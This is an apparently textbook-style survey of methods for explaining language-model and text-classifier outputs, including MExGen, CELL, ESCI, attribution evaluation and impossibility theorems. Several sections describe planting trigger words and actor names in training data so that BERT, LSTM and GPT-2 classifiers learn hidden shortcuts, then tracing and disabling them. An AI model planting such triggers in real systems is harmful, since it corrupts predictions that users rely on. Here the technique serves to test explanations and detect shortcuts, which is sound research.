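When only the model's text output is available, the tool has to get a new answer from the model and measure how similar it is to the original. MExGen offers several measures. One compares embeddings of the two answers, and BERTScore compares embeddings token by token. Another uses a separate model to check whether one answer follows logically from the other.

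### How the measure changes the explanation

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot, "Can I come in on Saturday?" The chatbot has two sentences of context and answers, "No, the clinic is closed on Saturday." We delete each context sentence in turn and score the new answer in two ways. Word overlap is the share of the original answer's seven words that reappear in the new answer. Agreement is 1 if the new answer gives the same verdict and 0 if it gives the opposite one.

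| Deleted sentence | New answer | Word overlap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays." | "No, you can't come in then." | 1/7 | 1 |
| "It is closed on Saturdays." | "Yes, the clinic is open on Saturday." | 5/7 | 0 |

A sentence's importance is how far the score falls from a perfect 1. By word overlap, the sentence about weekdays is more important than the one about Saturdays, by 0.86 to 0.29. By agreement, only the sentence about Saturdays matters. Both results are correct, because the weekday sentence supplied the word "clinic" and the Saturday sentence supplied the "no". A patient who wants to know why the answer was "no" needs the agreement measure.

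Real scalarizers also disagree, though usually less sharply. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained 1,000 news summaries with six scalarizers and compared the rankings. The rankings from BERTScore and from whole-answer embeddings had an average correlation of 0.91, but the correlations between log probability and the five text-only measures were only 0.43 to 0.58. Someone who has only text therefore gets a noticeably different explanation than probabilities would give.

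### MExGen: from sentences to phrases

MExGen saves queries by starting with large pieces of text and looking closely only at the important ones:

1. Split the context into sentences, leaving out anything the user doesn't want to score, such as the instructions.
2. Delete sentences, run the model and give each sentence a score.
3. Rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1, and select the highest-scoring sentences, up to a set number and above an optional threshold.
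4. Split the selected sentences into phrases or words, keep the others whole, and score all the pieces again.

The paper illustrates this with a short biography of Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, the answer becomes "Not in the context" and scores 0.01, so MExGen splits that sentence. Deleting "she rose to fame in the late 1990s" leaves a score of 1.0. Deleting "and raised" as well changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", which answers the question just as well but scores only 0.4. So a phrase can look important because deleting it changes the wording of the answer.

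The simplest way to score the pieces is to leave out one at a time. MExGen also offers C-LIME, a version of LIME that deletes at most two or three pieces at once, whereas LIME deletes about half the words on average. C-LIME sets the number of queries in proportion to the number of pieces, typically five or ten per piece. A third option, L-SHAP, estimates Shapley values from only combinations of neighbouring pieces.

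For an article with 20 sentences of 20 words each, MExGen scores the 20 sentences, then splits the top five into five phrases each. This leaves 25 phrases and 15 whole sentences, or 40 pieces, for the second round. The table leaves out the query for the original summary.

| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
| MExGen, leaving out one piece at a time | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| Leaving out one word at a time | 400 |
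| MExGen, with five C-LIME queries per piece in the second round | 20 + 200 = 220 |
| Five queries per word | 2,000 |
| LIME with default settings | 5,000 |

The saving depends on the first round finding the right sentences. If two sentences both state that the clinic is closed on Saturdays, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score about zero and MExGen may never split them. C-LIME can sometimes detect their effect by deleting both, but to save money on the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted only one sentence at a time in the first round.

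### Does MExGen find what matters?

To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pieces until at least 20% of the tokens were gone and measured how much the output changed from the original. They summarised each test as the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means the ranking placed influential text higher. They gave SHAP's partition explainer at least as many queries as MExGen.

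| Model and task | C-LIME | Leave one out | SHAP (partition explainer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, one-sentence news summaries | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, one-sentence news summaries | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions about a paragraph | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, all but the last row. Leaving out one piece at a time did nearly as well as the more elaborate methods, so a user with a small budget loses little by choosing it. But the test favours methods that work by small deletions, because it also consists of deletions. It can't show whether the same pieces would matter if someone rewrote them.

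An alternative that takes less computation is to ask the model itself. The researchers numbered the pieces of each article and asked two language models, Granite-3.3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, to list the ones that had mattered most for their summaries. C-LIME's rankings beat the models' own in every comparison. For Granite, measured by log probability, the areas were 18.9 for C-LIME and 9.5 for the model's own ranking on one news dataset, and 17.3 and 7.1 on the other. For DeepSeek-V3, measured by text similarity, they were 12.7 and 10.5 on the first dataset, but the gap was smaller on the second, at 14.1 and 13.5.

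This is good evidence that these two models couldn't reliably report which parts of an article their summaries depended on. But the comparison slightly favored MExGen, which ranked the pieces using the same measure as the test, while the models' prompt didn't mention that the test would involve deletions. The gap for DeepSeek-V3 was also narrow, so it's unclear how well newer models would do.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then showed highlighted articles to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. When asked which highlighting better explained how the model had produced its summary, 57% chose the BERTScore version and 35% the log-probability version. The researchers suggest that using only the model's text, without its probabilities, may sometimes involve no loss.

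That conclusion is too generous, because the participants judged plausibility, not faithfulness. They rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the automated tests. They saw no significant difference between C-LIME and SHAP's partition explainer, but C-LIME had done far better in the automated tests on the same model and dataset.

### CELL: a small change that alters the answer

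CELL explains an answer by finding a similar prompt that leads to a different one. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, state the task as a search for the prompt *x* that

minimises f(x₀, x), subject to g(x₀, y₀, y) ≥ δ

Here x₀ and y₀ are the original prompt and answer, *y* is the answer to *x*, and *f* counts the edits. The scoring function *g* measures the kind of change the user wants to understand, and δ is how large that change must be. One scoring function uses a model trained to predict which of two answers people would find more helpful. Another estimates the probability that the new answer contradicts the original.

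The simpler version of the search masks each word in turn, lets a small language model fill the gap, and runs the model under study on every edited prompt. If no answer passes the threshold, the search keeps the best edit and tries changing each remaining word. For a prompt of *n* words, this can take n(n + 1)/2 queries, or 91 for 13 words and 80,200 for 400.

The full version limits the number of queries it makes. It starts from several edited prompts, tries a few further changes to each, then drops the less promising ones and uses more queries on the rest. It also makes new edits to the original prompt, in case the early ones don't lead to a good result. Both versions can edit groups of neighbouring words instead of single words, which shortens the search, but neither guarantees the smallest possible edit.

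In ICX360's example, a model answers "Airline" to the question "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" After ten queries, CELL changes "way to" into "price to", and the answer becomes "$1,099". The scoring model labels this a contradiction, but the two answers don't contradict each other because they respond to different questions. The example shows, unsurprisingly, that the model responds to the word "price", and tells us little about why it recommended flying. Users should read both prompts and answers before relying on the label.

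Luss and colleagues tested CELL on two Llama models, using 500 prompts about moral questions. CELL found a less preferable answer for 88% to 95% of prompts and a contradictory one for 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the number of words per edit. On average, the edits changed about a sixth to a third of the prompt's length.

They also compared CELL with asking a language model to edit the prompt so that the answer would contradict the original. CELL's edits produced a contradiction 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the language model's edits. CELL had a large advantage because it could keep searching until a scoring model detected a contradiction, while the language model got one attempt. A fairer comparison would give the language model the result and let it try again.

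### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which adds noise to both explanations and behavioural tests. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and removing one word from the prompt doesn't change these probabilities. If we sample one answer with the word and one without it, they will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A tool that compares single answers would often attribute a chance difference to the word.

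Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided this by making the model always choose the most likely token and, for some models, also fixing the random seed. That makes an experiment repeatable but explains only one of the answers users might see. CELL has the same problem if it searches with random sampling, because each additional prompt it tries is another chance to find a contradiction by luck.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare whole collections of answers instead. Their method, published in December 2025, replaces each word in the prompt with a near-synonym and samples many answers to both versions, with 40 as the default in the sample code. It turns the answers into embeddings and computes the energy distance:

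E = 2A − B − C

*A* is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the altered one. *B* and *C* are the average distances among answers to the same prompt. If the word makes no difference, answers to different prompts are about as far apart as answers to the same prompt, and *E* is close to zero. To check whether a larger *E* could be due to chance, the method shuffles the answers between the two groups 500 times and counts how often the shuffled groups give an *E* at least as large.

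For a prompt of 60 different words with one synonym each, this takes 61 × 40 = 2,440 answers. If no word had any effect, about three would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. In the paper's medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues took as a sign that the model was stable. But a real effect too small to detect with that many answers could have produced the same result.

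They also found that the correlation between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's word rankings stabilized as they sampled more answers. This suggests that larger samples help, but it doesn't show whether repeated runs on one model would agree.

The method assumes that replacing a word with a synonym is a small change and that the embeddings reflect the differences that matter. But a synonym can hide a word's effect, which is why LIME-LLM forbids synonyms for important words. Replacing "allergic" with "hypersensitive" in a doctor's note may leave the advice unchanged, even though deleting the word could make that advice dangerous. The embeddings of "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may also be very similar despite the difference in dose.

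### Training a substitute to avoid queries

Repeated sampling makes explanations more reliable but requires more calls to the model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) presents ESCI, a method that instead collects 20,000 prompts and answers from the model in advance and trains a surrogate on them. The surrogate gives a low number, called an energy, to prompts and answers that belong together, and a high one to mismatched pairs. Some mismatched pairs combine part of a prompt with part of an answer to a different prompt, so that the surrogate learns which sentences go together.

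A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for a given sentence of the answer. Training rewards it when the sentences it selects fit the answer well and the ones it leaves out fit badly, and penalizes it for selecting too many. Once trained, the network can explain a new answer without querying the original model.

This assumes that new prompts resemble the training prompts and that sentences that usually go together also influence one another. The second assumption is risky because, if two sentences in a prompt both fit the answer, the surrogate may not identify which one the model used, whereas deleting them one at a time might reveal it.

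Rezaee and colleagues tested ESCI on biographies that language models wrote from lists of facts. They ran the model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others, and measured how much better the selected facts preserved a chosen sentence. The table shows this difference for Llama-3.1-8B on three measures. Word matching selects the facts whose wording resembles the sentence.

| Method | Logical agreement | Embedding similarity | Log probability |
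|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Word matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |

ESCI does better than word matching on logical agreement but much worse on the other two measures. LIME beats ESCI on all three. The paper concludes that ESCI outperforms the models' own explanations, which is true for Llama. The explanations from a second model, Gemma-2-9B, beat ESCI's on logical agreement (0.289 to 0.228) but did worse on the other two measures. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to specify the measure.

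ESCI's main advantage is that it can save queries. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that it needs fewer in total than LIME after 20 prompts, because LIME uses 1,000 for each prompt. But their prompts average only about 15 sentences, so leaving out one sentence at a time would take about 15 queries per prompt. ESCI would have to explain more than 1,300 prompts before it used fewer queries than that method, and updating the model could mean collecting the training answers again.

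## Planted shortcuts: testing explanations against a known answer

No measure could show whether ESCI, LIME or word matching was right, because nobody knew which facts the model had used. Explanations of classifiers have the same problem. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four explanations of one prediction by a BERT sentiment classifier. One method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME and another method give it the lowest, and the fourth puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier favours certain names can't use these scores to check.

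To know the correct explanation in advance, researchers trained classifiers on data in which made-up words determined some of the labels. They confirmed that the classifiers relied on those words, then checked which explanation methods found them.

### What gradient methods compute

Most of the methods they tested are white-box methods that use gradients. A token's gradient is a list of numbers as long as its embedding, and each method turns that list into one score differently:

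- **Gradient:** take the length of the list (the square root of the sum of squares) or its average.
- **Gradient times input:** multiply each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding, and add up the results.
- **Integrated gradients:** average the gradient at many points on a straight line from a baseline embedding to the real one, multiply by the difference between the two embeddings, and add up the results.

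Suppose a token has the embedding (0.5, 0.4) and the gradient (3, −4). The gradient's length is 5, its average is −0.5, and gradient times input is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1. The same token can look very important or almost irrelevant, depending on which of these formulas is used to score it.

Integrated gradients is meant to help when a model is so confident that its gradients almost vanish. If the probability is σ(x) and x is 6, the gradient is only 0.0025, and gradient times input is 0.015. Starting from a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 0.4975, which is the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9975. But a small gradient does not change the ranking of words within one text, because the sigmoid shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor.

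### Scores without a known answer

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was one of the broadest early comparisons, but it had no planted answer. It compared three gradient-based methods with LIME, sampled Shapley values and occlusion, which blanks out one word at a time. It applied them to BERT, a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of words, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another and classified the sentiment of film reviews and tweets.

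They measured five properties. Two were how well the scores matched the words people had highlighted and how well they predicted the model's confidence. Two more tested consistency, by checking whether similar internal activations went with similar explanations, both across retrained copies of a model and across texts. The fifth was faithfulness. To test it, they masked the highest-scoring words, 10% of the text at a time, and measured how quickly performance fell. The table shows the area under the resulting performance curve for BERT, where a lower value means a more faithful explanation.

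| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Gradient (length) | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |

When scores were averaged over all five properties, a gradient-based method came first or second for every combination of model and task. LIME was the best black-box method and came first in two of the nine combinations. The three black-box methods were better than the gradient-based ones only at indicating the model's confidence, which makes sense because they work by measuring changes in that confidence.

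The faithfulness scores are hard to interpret, though. On film reviews, even the best methods did about as well as random scores. For the CNN on tweets, LIME agreed with the human highlights much better than random scores (0.74 versus 0.57), yet masking its top words reduced the CNN's performance less than masking random ones. Perhaps LIME chose words that people find important but that have little effect on the CNN's predictions, or perhaps the masking test was misleading. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes the same ambiguity: a score near zero may mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the test can't detect faithfulness. To distinguish these cases, its protocol adds pairs of sentences that differ by one sentiment word, where the direction of the effect is known.

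Newer metrics have not removed the problem. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on film reviews, using four measures of faithfulness. Plain gradients came first on two measures and last on a third, and LIME came first on the fourth. The paper names DeepLIFT as the most faithful method overall, "particularly on soft metrics", but its table puts DeepLIFT near the bottom on both soft metrics.

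Another approach replaces words with fluent edits instead of masks. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that the results were consistent whichever model wrote the edits, unlike results from other replacement methods. That makes the test more repeatable, but it still has no known answer to compare the explanations with.

### Planting the answer

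Bastings and colleagues used short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted one of three rules in each dataset:

- **Single word:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Word in context:** the same, but only if a third special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

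To plant a rule, they copied real texts, inserted the special words at random positions and labeled the copies according to the rule. These copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word rules, they also put only one of the special words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither word alone reliably predicted the label.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test texts whose labels depended only on the special words, every classifier trained on the mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in those texts could have indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so a standard accuracy test would hardly have revealed the shortcut.

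The main measure was precision. For the single-word rule, this is how often the top-ranked word was the planted one. For the other rules, it is the share of the top two words that were planted. The table gives averages over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered texts, in which an "unknown word" token replaced each removed word. Integrated gradients used the baseline that worked best for each model.

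| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient (average) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

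White-box access helped a great deal on BERT, but only with the right formula. The length of the gradient found nearly every planted word, while the average of the gradient and the gradient times the input both did much worse than LIME. On the LSTM, the length of the gradient did poorly on the two-word rules, and LIME nearly matched the best gradient method. LIME was the only method that did reasonably well on both models with the same settings, which is useful when users don't know what kind of model they are querying.

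Its results still depended on its settings. With 100 altered texts instead of 1,000, precision for the single-word rule on toxic comments fell from 0.98 to 0.67 on BERT. Deleting words, as the original LIME library does, lowered BERT's averages for the two-word rules to about 0.66.

Precision can also hide a serious failure. On toxic comments with the word-in-context rule, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.59, but a reader would have had to check the top 77 words on average to find both planted words. If the words were ranked by the length of the gradient, the reader would have needed only the top two.

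These results put some other comparisons in doubt. An earlier study found planted words only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the study's use of averaged gradients and a similar version of integrated gradients. *LIME-LLM* narrowly beat integrated gradients at matching human highlights on BERT classifiers, but integrated gradients is a weak white-box baseline on BERT, so this doesn't show that black-box methods have caught up with white-box ones.

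Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier only once, and both kinds of model are now old. Later researchers have planted more realistic shortcuts, looked for them inside the network, and tried similar tests on current models.

### Tracing a shortcut through the network

Made-up words that always indicate the right label are an extreme kind of shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews instead. They arbitrarily chose one actor to appear in positive reviews and another to appear in negative ones, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify short extracts.

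Planting names in just 0.3% of the training reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "bad" one, and on negative reviews from 70% to 33% with the "good" one. When the names were in 1% of the reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review whose actor was associated with the wrong label. With names in 0.1% of reviews, accuracy still fell by 4 points, even though a fifth of those reviews contradicted the pattern.

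Anyone with query access could measure these effects by swapping names. Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find out how the names affected the prediction inside the model. They ran the model on a review with the "bad" actor, ran it again with a neutral name of the same length, and stored each component's output from the second run. They then repeated the first run, substituting one stored output at a time, and measured how much the gap between the two labels' scores changed.

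The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last layers. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. These heads attended strongly to the planted name and pushed the prediction towards its label. They relied on earlier layers that process each position separately, especially the first of these. Those earlier layers seem to retrieve what the model has learned about the name.

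As a check, the researchers gave the model a positive review with a neutral name and replaced only the activations along this route with those the "bad" name had produced. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when they changed the name itself, so the route accounts for more than half of the effect.

They turned this finding into an explanation method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads that push most strongly towards either label, and gives each token the score

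score = Σ (attention the head pays to the token × push towards a label that the head reads from the token)

where the sum runs over the selected heads. They tested whether HTA, LIME and integrated gradients gave the planted name a higher score than a random name in the same review. HTA and LIME separated the two kinds of name about equally well, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the scores, so it would be easier to choose a cut-off without knowing the answer. It also needs one run of the model, compared with 1,000 or 3,000 for LIME (the paper gives both figures).

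HTA had an advantage because its designers had first studied how this model handles this kind of shortcut. Its scores also mean something different from LIME's. In a review ending "Rating: 4/10", HTA gave the highest score to "10", where the rating becomes clear, while LIME gave it to "vampire". But Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that HTA may highlight a sentence's final full stop if the model gathers the meaning of the whole sentence there.

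Access to the internals helped most clearly by letting the researchers repair the model. When they switched off the selected heads, the average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than a point. The repair was incomplete, since accuracy on negative reviews with the "good" actor was still 11 points lower than on the originals. Other heads can also sometimes take over from those that are switched off.

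### Where explanations point when there is nothing to find

A planted shortcut shows whether a method finds a word that matters, but not what it highlights when no word does. To test the latter, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (*Explanation Bias is a Product*, December 2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. Some sequences contained only full stops and commas. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance, so across 1,000 test sequences the top-ranked token should have been equally likely to appear in any position.

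The table shows how uneven the positions were for the sequences of full stops and commas, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (as uneven as possible).

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SHAP (partition explainer) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

On ModernBERT, plain gradients were strongly biased towards the first token. Explanation methods were also biased towards particular tokens, such as full stops over commas. Explanations for ModernBERT generally had less position bias than those for BERT, but more token bias.

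Kamp and colleagues then trained both models to recognise texts about causes and effects, and both did so almost perfectly. Each test text joined three sentences of the same kind, and the researchers tried all six orders. Explanations for BERT gave slightly more weight to the last sentence, especially in texts without causal language. For ModernBERT on causal texts, LIME showed almost no position bias (0.01), while SHAP showed more (0.11).

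They expect these preferences to come from the explanation methods rather than the models, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Random labels guarantee that the data contain no signal, but a network trained on them may still be more sensitive to its first token, in which case an explanation that highlights that token is faithful. Disagreement between methods doesn't show whether the preference comes from the method or the model, because the methods measure different things.

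The results still suggest a simple precaution. Anyone using an explanation method can collect the highest-scoring word from each of a few hundred texts and check where those words appear. If most are in the first position regardless of topic, a high score there is weak evidence of a shortcut.

Two common faithfulness measures, one that removes the highlighted words and one that removes everything else, were close to zero for every method on the random data. They correctly showed that no token mattered much, but did not detect that some methods strongly favored certain tokens.

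### Planting a rule in the question

Retraining a model to plant a shortcut requires more than black-box access. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) instead writes the shortcut into the question as a rule. The study covers seven recent decision models, language models that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. In one test, the question includes an instruction to classify a routine clinical note as needing immediate care if it contains a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules require two code words together (an AND rule), and others require any one of two or three (an OR rule).

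Delaunay uses an interaction score for each pair of words to tell these rules apart. When there are only two words, the score is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. An AND rule gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR rule gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For "not" and "bad" in the toy classifier, the score is 0.7, which equals the extra term missing from LIME's weighted sum.

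Whether to measure the output as a probability or as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), depends on the rule. When two clues each support an answer, removing one may lower the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, although the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8. Delaunay found that using log-odds recovered OR rules more reliably when probabilities were extreme, but did worse on AND rules. Log-odds also magnify differences between tiny probabilities, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of rule to expect should try both scales.

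Someone with only query access can easily test an explanation method by putting a rule in the question, provided they first confirm that the model follows it. But a model may process an explicit instruction quite differently from a habit it learned in training, so a method that detects the rule may still miss the habit.

### From planted words to real shortcuts

Real shortcuts are often weaker and less clear-cut than planted ones. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, but that doesn't show that a classifier trained on the data relies on the word. *UNMASK* tests whether a model relies on a pattern by editing the pattern out and measuring the change in the model's output. Of ten patterns that predicted labels in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on a pairing of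 "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when that pairing appeared.

UNMASK covers only patterns that a short program can detect, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. Word scores are similarly limited, because when a classifier relies on sentence length, or on how many words two sentences share, there is no single word to highlight. A method's success at finding "#0" is little evidence that it would help with such shortcuts.

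Weak shortcuts can also be harder to trace inside a model. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted the actors' names less often, more components became involved, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names.

An explanation method can score perfectly on a planted shortcut without revealing the rule. Under the ordered-pair rule, a text has label 0 if "#0" comes before "#1" and label 1 if "#1" comes first. A method that highlights both words in both texts gets a precision of 1, but the highlights look the same for opposite predictions. Swapping the two words and querying the classifier again would show that their order matters, but the user would have to think of this test.

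## What has been proved about explanation from queries alone

Suppose a classifier misbehaves only on inputs that turn up once in every 10,000 random queries. The chance that 5,000 queries (LIME's default number) miss all of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

A tester who queries the model with random texts would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. LIME only deletes words from one text, so if the trigger is a word that the text doesn't contain, no number of its queries will find it. Someone with the same access could find the word by adding words to the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, trying each one takes 50,000 queries. If the trigger is a pair of words, there are about 1.25 billion pairs to try.

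An explanation can miss something for three reasons. The first is lack of access, where no feasible set of queries would settle the question but the weights or some other information would. The second is that the tool makes too few queries, or the wrong ones. The third is squeezing, where the tool has all the outputs it needs but loses the answer by reducing them to a few numbers. More access does not fix squeezing, which is the subject of several of the best-known impossibility theorems.

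### When attributions are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline, a property called local accuracy in SHAP. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

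They treated reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, such as "a slightly longer essay would get a higher grade" and "a slightly longer essay would get a lower grade", and must choose between them using only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The theorem says that for any complete and linear method,

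specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

A model that uses only one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose an essay grader looks only at length and gives a 500-word essay a 6. Completeness and linearity then require the score for length to be 6 minus the average grade on the baseline essays. Now take two such graders. Around 500 words, the first gives higher grades to longer essays and the second gives them lower grades. We can adjust the grades each gives to very short and very long essays until both average 5 on the baseline essays, so that length gets a score of +1 for both. A user who sees +1 and answers "longer is worse" with probability *p* is right about the second grader with probability *p* and about the first with probability 1 − *p*, and these always add up to 1.

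A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing a feature would raise the output, nor does a score of zero show that it has no effect. People do draw these conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on the survival results.

The loss here comes entirely from reducing the model's behavior to a set of scores. The theorem holds even when the scores are exact, so more queries wouldn't help. Access to the weights wouldn't help either, since integrated gradients is a white-box method and fails in the same way.

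Attributions may be more reliable on the models people train than on every possible model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more specific cases. They analysed a family of simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, and showed that under mild conditions the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, but none of text. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test of whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

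### Asking the question directly

The same paper also shows that a user who can say exactly what they want to know can query the model about that and skip the attribution.

Suppose the question is whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. We need to know in advance how steep the model can be, so assume that the output never changes faster than the feature does. The test samples *n* random values of the feature within the 5% range, queries the model on each, and reports that the feature matters if the output moves. Its specificity is 1, because a model that ignores the feature never moves. Its sensitivity is

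1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the change in output we care about (0.01), δ is the range of the feature (0.05) and *L* is the maximum steepness (1). The fraction comes to 0.4. If the output moves by 0.01 somewhere, it can't return to its starting value immediately, so it must differ from that value over a stretch about 0.02 wide, which is 40% of the range. Each query has a 40% chance of landing there, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

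Two queries are enough to learn the effect of deleting a single word, but the number needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Making enough queries solves this problem.

### Does the theorem apply to words?

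The theorem doesn't directly cover the way LIME and SHAP treat text, because it assumes that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for discrete features that take more than a few values, but LIME and SHAP treat each word as either present or absent.

The essay-length argument fails for a feature with only two values, such as whether a word is present, because there are no other values, like very short or very long lengths, at which the model's output could change to compensate. If a model uses one word and the baseline is the empty text, the word's score is the output with the word minus the output without it, which is exactly the effect of deleting it.

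When a text has two words, however, an explanation can fail to show that one of them affects the score. The second classifier below is the same as our toy classifier, except that it scores both one-word texts 0.4 higher.

| Text | Toy classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| not bad | 0.7 | 0.7 |

SHAP gives both classifiers the same values for "not bad", +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". But deleting "bad" lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.4 in the toy classifier and raises it to 0.8 in the second. Given only these SHAP values and the outputs for the empty and full texts, the deletion could change the probability by anywhere from −0.4 to +0.3, but a single query on the text "not" would give the exact change.

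The main lesson carries over to words, but "no better than guessing" is too strong. A reader can tell from the two SHAP values that "not" alone scores 0.3 higher than "bad" alone. Extreme values can even be conclusive. A probability can't change by more than 1, so a word can have a Shapley value of 1 only if adding it moves the output from 0 to 1 whichever of the other words are present.

Günther and colleagues found that SHAP, like anchors, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. It is also informative for functions on a finite grid, the closest case in their paper to words that are present or absent. But being informative is a weak standard, because an explanation can meet it by ruling out a pattern of predictions the user doesn't care about.

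Their grid result also fails if two features always take the same value in real data. SHAP values then depend on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, and those outputs can be anything without affecting real predictions. Text comes close to this when two words nearly always appear together, such as "San" and "Francisco". Much of what SHAP reports about them depends on the model's outputs for text that contains only one of the two.

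### Yes-or-no features

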